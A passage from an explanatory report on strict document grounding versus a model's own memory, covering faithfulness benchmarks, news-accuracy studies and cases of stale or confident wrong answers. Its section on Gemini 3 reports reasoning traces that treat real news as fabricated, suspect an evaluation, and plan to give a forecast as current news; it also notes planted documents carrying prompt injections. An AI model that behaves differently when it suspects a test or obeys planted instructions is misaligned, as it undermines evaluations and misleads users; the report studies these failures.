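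Specific facts and general knowledge are often closely related. One example in the instructions for marking facts treats Beyoncé's occupation, which includes "singer", as a value for the database. A model can look up that she is a singer, but it must have learned what a singer is to interpret a sentence about her cancelling a tour. It also needs enough general knowledge to choose the right lookup. When asked who wrote the screenplay for the film *Mary's Ankle*, Co-LMLM looked up the year, the genre and the director but never the screenwriter, although a forced lookup found the answer.

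Marking facts automatically is also unreliable. Feldman and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 check 790 of their annotations. It judged 89.1% to be real facts that the annotator hadn't already marked in the same document, but only 76.1% to be correct in every respect. Some of the generated questions revealed facts the model was supposed to look up. One asked what position a scientist had held before becoming a reader at a university, which revealed his later promotion. Training on such questions can put those facts back into the weights.

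Even perfect marking would leave a problem with facts that a reader needs to understand a document. Suppose a lease requires the tenant to give notice by Michaelmas, and the tenant asks whether a letter sent on October 3 is in time. Michaelmas falls on September 29, a fact that could be stored in a database as an entity, a relation and a value. A model that lacks this fact can repeat the clause but can't answer the question. An LMLM could look up the date only if its database contained more than the lease, which strict context-only grounding doesn't allow.

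## What strict grounding costs

A tenant whose assistant can't explain Michaelmas can look up the date. The loss is more serious when background knowledge would have exposed a mistake in the document. Suppose a hospital letter lists a patient's dose of levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, as 100 mg once a day. Doctors prescribe this drug in micrograms, and 100 micrograms is an ordinary dose, so the typist probably wrote the wrong unit and made the dose a thousand times too large. Nothing in the letter reveals the error, so if the patient asks how much to take, a context-only system will answer "100 mg once a day" and cite the correct line.

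The hospital could supply a drug reference along with the letter. A strict system could then report that the two documents conflict without using its memory. But someone has to foresee which reference each document needs.

### Tasks that need the model's own knowledge

How much a model loses by keeping to a document depends on the task. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2026) uses the same conflicts between a model's beliefs and a passage in four kinds of task. In one conflict, the model believes the most common occupation in the village of Kodimunai is fishing, but the passage lists fields such as IT and medicine.

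| Knowledge the task needs | What the model has to do | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Copy the sentence that answers the question | The sentence on IT and medicine |
| The document's | Answer only from the passage | IT and medicine |
| The model's own | Ignore the passage | Fishing |
| Both | Combine the passage with its own knowledge | Both answers |

Sun and colleagues built the conflicts using questions from existing collections that had at least two acceptable answers. They asked each model, in several wordings, whether each answer was correct, and kept a question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other. They used the passage supporting the rejected answer as a plausible contradiction, and had GPT-4o rewrite the passage supporting the accepted answer to make an implausible one. For a question about the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the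 plausible contradiction to the model's explanation is that Mars's gravity caused them, and the implausible one is that an alien dance party did.

Contradictions between a passage and a model's beliefs made little difference when the model only had to copy a sentence, as in *Three Regimes*, where compliance was perfect. But when models had to answer questions about the document, every model did worse if the passage contradicted its beliefs, even though the prompt told it to use only the passage. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with passages that agreed with its beliefs.

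The largest fall came on questions that needed the model's own knowledge, where a plausible contradiction cut GPT-5.2's share of correct answers from 89.2% to 33.7%. An implausible one cut it only to 71.8%. Answers counted as correct if they were consistent with what the model had said earlier, so some of the lost answers may have been false. The prompt had also told the model to ignore the passage, so the fall happened because the model failed to disregard text and is not a direct effect of strict grounding.

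It does show the risk a developer takes in making a model follow its documents more closely. Sun and colleagues did this by adding an explanation arguing that the contradicting answer was right. The table gives accuracy when the contradiction was plausible, with and without the explanation.

| Model | Document questions, without | Document questions, with | Own-knowledge questions, without | Own-knowledge questions, with |
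|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 28.5% | 42.2% | 18.4% | 6.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 48.9% | 47.2% | 11.9% | 7.4% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 16.0% | 20.2% | 31.6% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.2% | 57.4% | 48.5% | 28.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70.2% | 85.5% | 25.7% | 4.1% |

Four of the five models got better at following the document, but all five got worse at answering from memory. Repeating the passage several times also improved answers to document questions and did less harm to answers from memory.

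The figures for document questions are somewhat uncertain. When Sun and colleagues retested Mistral with instructions of different strengths, it scored 44–46% with agreeing passages and 54–58% with plausible contradictions, whereas the main results were higher with agreeing passages. The fall on own-knowledge questions appeared in both tests.

### Does suppressing memory make models misread?

*FaithfulRAG* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger objection, arguing that forcing a model to distrust its memory damages its ability to understand the document. Strict grounding would then fail even on questions the document answers.

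The evidence comes from testing Llama 3.1 8B on edited versions of two question sets, MuSiQue and SQuAD, in which wrong names replace the right ones. The researchers asked each question with and without the document. If the model gave the same wrong answer both times, they attributed the error to its memory. If the document changed the model's answer to a wrong one that appeared in the text, they counted the error as a misreading. The table gives each type of error as a share of all questions, and the totals include other types of error. CAD and COIECD are the decoding methods that strengthen the document's influence on each word.

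| Method | MuSiQue: memory | MuSiQue: misreading | MuSiQue: all errors | SQuAD: memory | SQuAD: misreading | SQuAD: all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 13.6% | 5.2% | 32.1% | 16.4% | 7.1% | 30.5% |
| CAD | 8.8% | 10.8% | 27.4% | 10.7% | 12.5% | 28.7% |
| COIECD | 5.7% | 17.7% | 34.1% | 7.2% | 20.2% | 35.0% |
| FaithfulRAG | 7.4% | 6.0% | 21.4% | 9.0% | 3.1% | 15.5% |

Both decoding methods reduced memory errors and increased misreadings, as the objection predicts. But the added misreadings may be the same failures, classified differently. A model that can't find the answer in a document still has to write something. It may give the answer it remembers from training or, if the decoding method suppresses that answer, a wrong name from the document.

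The totals are therefore more informative, and they are mixed. CAD made fewer errors than the unmodified model, and COIECD made more. COIECD's total would support the objection, but it conflicts with the paper's main results. Those show COIECD answering 70.5% and 71.8% of the same two sets correctly, more than the unmodified model, while the error table implies 65.9% and 65.0%. The SQuAD analysis has a further problem, because the error types listed for each of two prompting methods add up to the other method's total.

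Unedited documents are a cleaner test because they seldom conflict with the model's memory, so any drop in accuracy is a pure loss. The unmodified model scored 84.0% on MuSiQue and 95.2% on SQuAD. CAD scored 81.9% and 91.1%, and COIECD 83.3% and 95.1%. KRE, a role-playing prompt, did much worse, scoring 38.3% and 81.4%, and it often made the model refuse to answer on MuSiQue. Suppressing the model's memory therefore lowered accuracy by at most about four points in most of these tests, though ParamMute's results suggest that heavier suppression can do more harm.

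Zhang and colleagues' own method, FaithfulRAG, uses the model's memory to find relevant parts of the document. The model first writes background on the question from memory and splits it into separate facts. Software then finds the parts of the document most similar to those facts. The model drafts an answer from these parts, checks whether they are reliable and sufficient, and brings in more of the document if they aren't. FaithfulRAG beat the unmodified model on the unedited documents too, by 1.3 and 1.4 points.

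It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from memory. Removing one of the steps in which the model writes out its knowledge lowered the score by one or two points, but the process still included other recalled facts. Removing the whole reasoning stage lowered the score by 22.2 points. Much of the benefit may come from making the model read carefully in several passes, which a context-only system could also do.

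*MemoReason* (2026) also provides evidence that memory helps models read. It builds factual and fictitious documents from the same templates, so the structure of the text and the logic of the questions stay the same. Models did worse on the fictitious versions. They may understand familiar subjects better, or they may be recalling some of the factual answers without reading the document.

### Believing a wrong document

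A model that follows documents perfectly will also follow wrong ones. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how often models did this, using 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places. They altered the answer in each document by different amounts. The altered numbers ranged from a tenth of the true value to ten times it. In the questions about names, "Bob Green" might become "Rob Greene" or, in the most extreme version, "Blob Lawnface".

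They also included cases in which the document was right and the model's memory was wrong. Wu and colleagues point out that without such cases, a model could get a perfect score by ignoring every document. The table covers questions on which exactly one of the two sources was right.

| Model | Followed a wrong document | Kept its own correct answer | Followed a correct document |
|---|---|---|---|
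| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 84.1% |

These models are now outdated, but the pattern in their results is still instructive. The further a document's value was from the model's own answer, the less often the model adopted it. Without a document, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation as 20 mg. The reference figure was 30 mg. It accepted a document giving 45 mg but rejected one giving 300 mg and went back to 20 mg. A model that behaves this way might catch the thousandfold error in the levothyroxine letter, but it would repeat a dose that was 50% too high.

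*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) rewards models for following a wrong document, which *ClashEval* counts as an error. Long and colleagues took their science questions for CopyPasteLLM from its counterfactual test. In one question, the document supports the claim that wood floats because it is magnetic, and that answer counts as correct. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly from memory, but gave the document's answer only 47.5% of the time. Developers have to decide whether a model should follow wrong documents before they can tell whether a higher score on either test is an improvement.

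Two other parts of *FaithEval* test behaviour that most users would want under any policy. In one, the documents omit the detail that the question asks about. A passage might give 2015 figures for carpooling and public transport in Dallas when the question is about 2009. The prompt told the models to reply "unknown" in such cases, but all 18 scored lower than on the original documents, by 13.6 to 68.4 points. Microsoft's Phi-3-medium fell from 75.8% to 7.4%. Asking the models to explain their reasoning helped, but the best reached only 71.8%. A newer proposal, *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026), tests each question with both a sufficient and an insufficient document.

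In the other, the documents contradict each other. One version of a text about *Life of Pi* names the tiger Richard Parker, and another names it William Shakespeare. The models had to reply "conflict". OpenAI's GPT-4 models did so in 89% of cases on average, and Microsoft's Phi-3 models in 6%. When given only one version, most models answered as well from the fabricated text as from the original. Command R, for example, gave the expected answer for 88% of the fabricated passages and 81% of the original ones.

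### Newer models and planted documents

Newer models still accept bad documents readily. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced the treatments in clinical trial reports with substitutes ranging from made-up words to toxic substances, then asked several frontier models which treatment worked better. The models overwhelmingly took the reports at face value and answered confidently, without caveats. Mo and colleagues conclude that current models arguably put too much weight on faithfulness.

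That judgement seems right for the toxic substances but less so for the made-up words. A drug approved after a model's training cutoff also has a name the model has never seen. People would supply a report on such a drug so that the model accepts the report, but a model that rejected unfamiliar treatments would reject the new drug too.

Warning Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 that a document might contain errors made them reject most false sentences in Jeripity Venkata's tests. But every sentence in that experiment was false, so a model that rejected everything in its documents would have done just as well. The test shows that a warning can make models less likely to follow a document, but it doesn't show that they can tell accurate documents from inaccurate ones.

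Documents can also contain deliberate falsehoods. Anyone who can add material to a source the retriever searches, such as a public website or a shared folder, may be able to put a false claim in front of the model. A strict system will repeat the claim with a citation, which makes the claim look checked. Sun and colleagues warn that blind adherence to the context may also make prompt injection more likely to succeed, because planted text can contain instructions as well as false facts.

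The operator's main protection is therefore control over who can add documents. Having another model check the answers may also help, but sometimes only if that model disobeys its instructions. One passage in *Task Matters* recommended treating toothache by sanding down the decayed part of the tooth and applying motor oil. A model repeated this advice, and GPT-4o, which was judging the answer and had been told not to fact-check, marked it wrong because it was dangerous. That verdict could protect a patient, but it is an error as a measure of whether the answer was faithful to the passage.

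### Weighing the document against memory

A system could instead follow either the document or the model's own answer, whichever is more likely to be right. Wu and colleagues report that models followed the document more often when they had given their own answer a low probability, and that using these probabilities to settle conflicts improved accuracy. *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024) also tests rules that compare a model's confidence in its own answer with its confidence in the document's. Such a system could reject an obvious error in a document, as a good doctor would reject a letter that prescribes a thousand times the normal dose.

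Whether such judgement beats a strict rule depends on how often the documents are wrong. Suppose exactly one source is right in each disagreement, and let q be the share of disagreements in which it is the model's memory. A system that always follows the document is right in 1 − q of these cases. On the *ClashEval* figures, Claude Opus deciding for itself would be right in

0.585q + 0.901(1 − q)

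of them. The two are equal when q is about 0.14. For GPT-4o, which was worse at rejecting bad documents, the break-even point is about 0.23. If memory is right in only one disagreement in twenty, as might happen with a carefully maintained collection, the strict rule wins with either model. With pages from an open web search, the model's judgement could easily be better.

A stronger model, or a good confidence rule, would lower the break-even point. But a confidence rule is least helpful when a well-known fact has recently changed. An older model might have such high confidence in the name Nur-Sultan that the rule rejects a correct report of the change back to Astana. Judging a document by its plausibility has a similar weakness, because most mistakes in real documents are presumably plausible, and GPT-5.2 was misled far more by plausible passages than by implausible ones.

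### Showing both answers

The system can also leave the choice to the user by giving both answers and labelling where each came from. For the levothyroxine letter, it might report that the letter gives 100 mg, then add that doctors normally prescribe this drug in micrograms and that this information is not from the letter. The patient then knows to ask the pharmacist about the unit.

Models are poor at combining a supplied passage with their own knowledge unaided. In the tasks that needed both sources, Sun and colleagues told the models to use both and to list every correct option. When the contradictions were plausible, the five open models chose exactly the right pair in at most 2.1% of cases. The best result rose only to 10.2% when the context included a passage for each answer and an instruction to include contradictory information.

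GPT-5.2 had an F1 score of 59.7 on that version. F1 gives partial credit for an incomplete list. Naming one of two correct answers and nothing else earns 66.7, so the score isn't evidence that GPT-5.2 usually named both.

Results were better on *FaithEval*'s conflict test, at least for the GPT-4 models, perhaps because the reply was a single set word. But on ordinary documents without conflicts, the instruction to look for them lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 90% to 85% and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%.

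Instead of relying on one reply, a developer can run the model twice, with and without the document, and have software display the two answers side by side. In DisentQA, the document influenced the answer the model gave from memory, and separate runs prevent this. The method works for short questions but is much harder to apply to a long summary, because someone would first have to turn every claim into a question.

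### The case for leaving judgement out

Defenders of strict grounding can reply that letting a model weigh its sources and overrule a document brings back the problem they wanted to remove, because a reader can no longer tell from the answer which source prevailed or why. The choice depends on probabilities that the user never sees and that may change with the next version of the model. If the answer is wrong, there may be no passage to correct.

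With a strict system, the operator can trace a false claim to a document and find out who added it. Someone still has to judge whether the documents are reliable, but that person can be identified and can explain the decision. The hospital can find the typing error in the levothyroxine letter and check what else the same typist sent out.

Showing both answers partly answers this objection, because the document's answer remains visible and unaltered. But the answer from the model's memory has no source, so the user can check it only by looking elsewhere. Even a bare warning that a dose looks unusual is a claim from the model's memory. If such warnings are often wrong, users will learn to ignore them.

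The reply is strongest when someone is responsible for the documents. It is weaker when a search engine has picked them from the open web, because tracing a false claim to an anonymous page doesn't help a person who has already acted on it.

### Which uses suit each policy

Strict grounding suits questions about what a document contains. A lawyer reviewing a contract is often looking for unusual terms, so a model that replaced an odd notice period with the customary one would hide what the lawyer needed to see. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continued training of frontier models, uses *FaithEval*'s tests of missing and contradictory information and relates both to legal practice, where case files can be incomplete and searches can return conflicting material. It omits *FaithEval*'s test that rewards accepting false scientific claims, which is less relevant to a lawyer's work. Auditors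 and people summarising witness statements have similar needs, as does a historian checking what a 2020 encyclopedia gave as the capital of Kazakhstan.

Weighing the sources makes more sense for a general assistant that answers everyday questions from web searches. Its users mostly want to know what is true, nobody has vetted the pages, and many of the facts are stable enough for the model's memory to be useful. For recent events, the assistant should rely less on its memory.

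Showing both answers is most useful to people who can settle the disagreement themselves, such as a pharmacist checking a prescription or a journalist checking a quotation. Settling it takes them time, so showing both answers makes more sense for important facts than for every sentence of a summary.

One document may need different policies for different users. A clerk entering the levothyroxine letter in a hospital's records has to write "100 mg", because the record should show what the letter contained. The patient should get a warning to call the pharmacist before taking anything.

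## What is lost when assistants mix documents with memory

A general assistant sometimes answers without searching the web, so it has no pages to weigh against its memory. When it does search, it may dismiss current pages as invented, or accept one new fact while still basing its other assumptions on older training data. Context-only grounding would have prevented some of these failures but not all.

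### Answering without a search

On January 3, 2026, the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas. Hours later, Brian Barrett, executive editor of Wired, asked chatbots about it. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) recounts that ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen," and added that the United States had not invaded Venezuela. ChatGPT also suggested reasons for the user's supposed confusion, such as sensational headlines and misinformation on social media.

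Perplexity, an AI search engine, replied that no credible reporting supported the question's premise and that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". It attributed contrary claims to misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's assistant did not make this mistake.

Wired described the wrong answers as "expected behavior", because a model's knowledge ends at its training cutoff. The version of ChatGPT in the test had a cutoff of September 2024, more than a year before the raid.

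The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research centre at Columbia University, asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5. This time ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the cutoff alone can't explain the first answer. The Tow Center blames search routing, the automated step that determines from a question's wording and context whether to search. Searching takes time and computing power, so assistants don't do it for every question. If the router wrongly classifies a question as answerable from training, the model answers from memory. The companies do not disclose how their routers classify questions.

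Perplexity's spokesperson told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and therefore used fewer resources on it, which could have led to an answer from old data.

The retest doesn't show what changed between the two answers. By January 5, many more articles about the raid were online, and OpenAI had had time to intervene. Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after reading a query from Barrett about the wrong answers, and found the problem gone. He assumed that OpenAI had patched it, but a router that handles the same question differently from one attempt to the next could also explain what he saw. Republic World (2026) also put a set of questions about the capture to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok, and found most of them, but not all, accurate.

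A longer test gives better evidence of inconsistency. For ten weeks from mid-July 2026, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok the same 22 questions every day. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that the answers were usually right and that the models resisted well-known false claims. But some answers changed from day to day. Asked when England had last won a major football trophy, several models answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. On September 15, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

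### Expected behaviour or a defect

Marcus sees the Maduro answers as a limit of the technology. He thinks language models always remain stuck at the time of their training, and that the search added to them is only sometimes reliable.

The Columbia Journalism Review article rejects the phrase "expected behavior" because it shifts responsibility to users, who can't see or control what the router does. OpenAI's marketing promises that ChatGPT will choose whether to search based on the question, and Perplexity's marketing promises real-time content from the web. The article argues that a product has a defect if it makes that promise and then doesn't search when someone asks a plain question about current events.

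Much of this disagreement is over whether to judge the model, which has no access to information about the raid without search, or the product, which can look it up with a working search tool. The argument for calling the failure a defect is stronger, since people use the product.

The cutoff and the routing don't excuse the denial, though. A model whose data ends in September 2024 has no evidence about what did or didn't happen in January 2026, so without a search it should have said it couldn't know. Perplexity's answer dismissed the question even though it included the date that made this caution necessary.

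A context-only system should not have denied the raid, because without a document about it, the system would have had to abstain. Such a system also needs no router to choose between searching and remembering, since every factual answer requires a document. However, it must search even to name the capital of Hungary, and it can't tell the user what happened in the raid until someone publishes an article and the search finds it.

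ChatEurope, a project of 15 European partners led by the news agency Agence France-Presse, already runs a chatbot that answers only from a curated collection of its partners' articles and links to them. It resembles Gemini Notebook in this respect, except that editors choose the sources. Users sent it almost 89,700 messages between July 2025 and October 2026. In a review of those 16 months, ChatEurope (2026) reports that the approach works as long as the articles contain the answer.

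The project had more trouble making the model rely on the articles instead of its general knowledge than connecting the articles to the chatbot. The project first used the fastest model available, but that model's answers left out details from the articles, so the project switched to a slower, more capable one. The chatbot is more likely to use articles from the wrong time when a question doesn't specify a period, so restricting it to journalism hasn't removed the problem of old information.

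Many users also wanted advice about their own situation, such as their pension rights after moving to another EU country, which news articles can't give. Roughly one question in ten was about the chatbot itself, such as who developed it or whether it is neutral. This is the project's own account and has no error rates, so it can't show how much more accurate the chatbot is than a general assistant.

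### How often assistants get the news wrong

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the largest study of AI assistants' answers about the news. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. The journalists found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attributions, in 31% of answers and major accuracy problems in 20%.

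The 45% could include answers that had every fact right but named the wrong source, so it is not the share of answers that were false. Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

Outdated information was one of the most common problems. The broadcasters questioned the assistants in late May and early June 2025, after Pope Francis had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him. RTHK's *AI not a reliable source of news, study finds* (2025) reports that ChatGPT still told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that Francis was Pope. Copilot and Gemini told the Dutch broadcasters NOS and NPO the same.

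An assistant limited to current news articles would probably have named Leo. It would also have had a source for each claim, which might have reduced the sourcing problems behind the 31% figure. But the journalists also judged whether answers separated opinion from fact and gave enough context, and an assistant that uses only its documents can still fail at both.

The EBU wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The assistants have changed a lot since then, so newer evidence has to come from other organisations.

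Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) covers chatbot answers about the American elections of November 3, 2026. Forum AI, a company that evaluates models, found at least one factual error in almost 40% of answers from eight models. Innovating for the Public Good, a non-profit organisation, tested seven chatbots with real voters' questions and found a clear factual error in 5.1% of answers. The two figures differ too much for either to be treated as a general error rate. Forum AI's figure was also reported in the press without the number of questions or the scoring method.

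The non-profit's results were worse for questions about how to vote, where 13.9% of answers were inaccurate or out of date. Claude made such errors in a third of its answers, Copilot in a quarter and ChatGPT in a tenth. Anthropic objected that part of the test had used a programming interface, where some of Claude's protections might not have been active. The non-profit replied that it had compared both ways of accessing the models and got similar results. Voting rules and deadlines change between elections, so a model's memory is a poor source for them even when it is accurate about the past.

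### Current documents treated as fiction

An assistant can be given the right documents and still contradict them. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 a day before its release. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) describes the exchange, based on his posts on X. Gemini kept responding that the year was 2024, when its pretraining data ended. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and screenshots of search results, it responded that they were fabricated and cited supposed signs of AI manipulation.

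Karpathy then realised he had forgotten to turn on the search tool. With the tool on, Gemini checked the headlines, accepted the date and apologised.

Gemini couldn't check the date without search, but that doesn't explain why it rejected articles that Karpathy had already put in the context. It accepted the same information once it came through the search tool, so how the information arrived seems to have mattered. This is partly reasonable, since a user can forge a screenshot more easily than a search result, but a model that treats everything its user supplies as unreliable is useless for answering questions about the user's documents.

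Search doesn't always settle the matter either. In February 2026, Jeff Kaufman, who blogs as jefftk (2026), in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, published excerpts from four traces of Gemini 3.0 Pro. A trace is the text a reasoning model writes before its answer. His questions and the traces were as follows:

| Question | What the trace contained |
|---|---|
| Who leads the Department of War? | News dated 2026 and a second Trump term looked like satire or an alternate reality |
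| Which language models are at the frontier? | GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 were speculative models from hypothetical scenarios |
| Did the vice president host an episode of *The Charlie Kirk Show*? | The search results were almost certainly simulated, and the question was probably a test |
| What are the most surprising events of 2026 so far? | The clock might be wrong, the user might want predictions, or a testing mode might be active |

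Gemini correctly named Pete Hegseth in answer to the question about the Department of War. Kaufman writes that the model nearly always reaches a reasonable answer, so the main loss in his examples is time and computing. The trace for the last question is more worrying because it shows Gemini planning to answer as if the user wanted a forecast presented as current news. Such an answer could report a prediction as an event, although Kaufman doesn't claim that this one did.

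In the trace for the question about the vice president, the model treated the date in the prompt, February 12, 2026, as further evidence of a test. Developers include the date to help a model interpret new information, but here it made that harder.

*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the same pattern in editing. Its author, who writes a newsletter about recent events in AI, asked Gemini 3 for help with a draft. In the trace, Gemini 3 treated the draft as fiction set in 2025, partly because the system prompt gave the date as November 18, 2025 and the draft mentioned GPT-5. In another conversation, the author asked for recent news and then whether Gemini was in an evaluation, and Gemini 3 denied its own existence in the trace.

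Gemini could also reproduce a "canary string", a unique code included in the BIG-bench benchmark's files so that developers can keep them out of training data. The author concludes that Google probably trained the model on a broad range of test material. A model that has seen many tests during training might more readily interpret an odd prompt as another test, but the post's examples can't establish that link.

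A true report of a recent event can look to a model like a counterfactual document, because both are fluent texts that contradict its training. Researchers have tested models with counterfactual documents for years, so a model has some basis for treating such a report as a possible test. But a model that judges documents by their plausibility may reject surprising news, which is often what a user most needs it to accept.

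If suspicion of a test changes a model's answers, its results on counterfactual documents may not predict how it treats real ones. The Gemini examples don't show that this happens, because Kaufman's answers remained mostly reasonable.

These are all anecdotes about one generation of Gemini, and people publish such conversations because they are strange. The displayed traces also only summarized the computation. But Kaufman noted that people had known about the problem since at least November and that he still saw it often in February. It is unclear whether later models share the problem. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a newer model, got a deadline wrong in the election tests, but a wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the model treated its documents as suspect.

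Context-only grounding would probably have helped with the answers, because a strict instruction to report what the articles contain should work whether or not the model believes they are genuine. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, followed such an instruction every time in *Three Regimes*. Gemini 3 could have told Karpathy the date in his articles even if it still called them forgeries in its trace. The instruction might not have reduced the time spent on the trace, though, and the model would have followed it just as well if the articles had been forged.

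### A new date with old assumptions

Many developers state the current date in the prompt. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, Stanford University, 2026) tested whether this changes anything beyond a model's answer when someone asks the year.

They measured a model's current year in two ways. The declared year is the one the model gives when asked directly, averaged over ten wordings. The implied year comes from verb tense. After "In 1960 there", a model should continue with "was", and after "In 2040 there", it should continue with something like "will". For each year y, van Adrichem and colleagues added up the probabilities of "was" and "were" to get p_y(past), and those of "is", "are" and "will" to get p_y(future). The implied year is the first y for which

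p_y(past) < p_y(future).

The tense a model uses is a good clue to when its pretraining data ends. In 13 base models given no date in the prompt, the year implied by tense differed from the end of the data by 0.85 years on average. An older method, based on perplexity, was off by 2.71 years.

Models acquire the declared year later, during instruction tuning. Before tuning, the small open model OLMo2-1B gave widely varying years for the ten wordings, averaging 2011. After tuning, it gave 2023 every time. When van Adrichem and colleagues added 200 to the years in the tuning data, the declared year became 2223, but the implied year was 2022.

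They then put "The current year is" in the system prompt, followed by each year from 1900 to 2250. A version of OLMo2-1B that had seen such prompts during tuning declared the right year in 94.6% of the 351 cases, but the year implied by its verbs was right in only 1.7%. For a version that had not seen such prompts during tuning, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%. With 1988 in the prompt, the first version said the year was 1988 but used verbs as if it were 2022.

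These figures may overstate how complete the failure is in practice. Only an exact match counted as a success, and no deployed assistant needs to operate in 1900 or 2250. The implied year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so all six successes (the 1.7%) came from those 12 years, which are also the most realistic ones. One was 2029, for which both measures were right.

Other models gave mixed results. The table shows how often each measure exactly matched the year in the prompt.

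| Model | Declared year | Implied year |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Larger models did not consistently do better. Qwen3.5-27B had the best result for the implied year, but Gemma 3 27B did worse than Gemma 3 12B on both measures. The 94.6% and 1.7% therefore describe one small model. More generally, a model that declares the correct year may still use a tense that doesn't match it.

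The two measures also seem to depend on different parts of the model's computation. In OLMo2-7B, van Adrichem and colleagues found a single direction in the model's vectors that links a year to a tense. When they replaced one year's component along that direction with another year's, the verb's tense changed to match. They found no equally consistent location for the declared year.

An edit to the weights aimed at tense brought the implied year within six years of the target in all eight cases tested, but the declared year stayed at 2022 or 2023. An edit aimed at the declared year changed that year but left the implied year nearly untouched.

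The study measured the next word after a short phrase, not answers to users' questions. The researchers also ran two tests to recover the current year from the model's factual knowledge, but neither gave a clear result. So there is no direct evidence that a model with the right date in its prompt will give outdated facts. The split does resemble Kaufman's traces, in which Gemini had the date and still treated the year as hypothetical. It is also a reason for caution about prompts that tell a model to assume its memory ends in some earlier year, since the model may change little beyond the date it states. Similarly, in code, small models often kept using Python functions even though the prompt said they had been removed.

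Context-only grounding doesn't prevent outdated answers. Suppose an article from 2025 reports that Americans will elect a new Congress on November 3, 2026, and someone asks about the election in December 2026. The answer "Americans will elect a new Congress on November 3" matches the article, so a grounding checker would pass it even though the election is over. An extraction-only prompt would make the error more likely, because it discourages the model from changing "will elect" to "elected".

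The system could put today's date in the context, but the model still has to match the tense of its answer to that date, which many models in the study failed to do. As with Nur-Sultan in the 2020 encyclopedia, a safer answer includes the date of the source. For example, "An article from 2025 gave November 3, 2026, as the date of the election" is correct whenever someone reads it.

### Losing track of where a claim came from

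These failures can produce the same answer, so a developer can't tell from the answer alone which repair is needed. When DeepSeek named Starmer as prime minister, it may have failed to search, found a page from before July, or found a current page and treated it as fiction. A developer would address the first by changing the router, the second by filtering pages by date, and the third by telling the model to accept the page.

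Some claims in mixed answers have no single source. Full Fact asked how many people had reached the United Kingdom in small boats in the first half of 2026. On August 4, Gemini answered 12,210. The fact-checkers worked out that Gemini had subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from the total of 14,526 up to August 1. The subtraction was right, but the total included the arrivals on August 1, so Gemini wrongly counted them in the first half of the year.

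A reader who searched the official statistics would not have found 12,210 listed as the figure for those six months. A context-only system that bans calculation would have avoided the error. One that allows calculation could have made the same mistake, but a careful reader could have spotted the extra day if the system had to show both numbers with their dates.

Readers also can't tell from the wording whether an answer is correct. In the election tests, Forum AI asked Claude why people should vote for Don Davis, a congressman from North Carolina. Claude described him as a former school superintendent, but someone else had held that post, Infobae reports. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, thinks the underlying problem is that assistants use the same confident tone whether an answer is correct, outdated or about something that hasn't happened yet. He wants them to check live, authoritative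 sources for facts that change, and to be able to disclose the sources they cite.

Citations don't fully restore the connection between a claim and its source. Almost a third of the answers in the EBU study had serious sourcing problems, and Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* concluded that all eight AI search engines it compared were bad at citing news. Even when a citation supports a claim, the model may have recalled the claim from memory and added the citation afterwards, which is called post-rationalisation.

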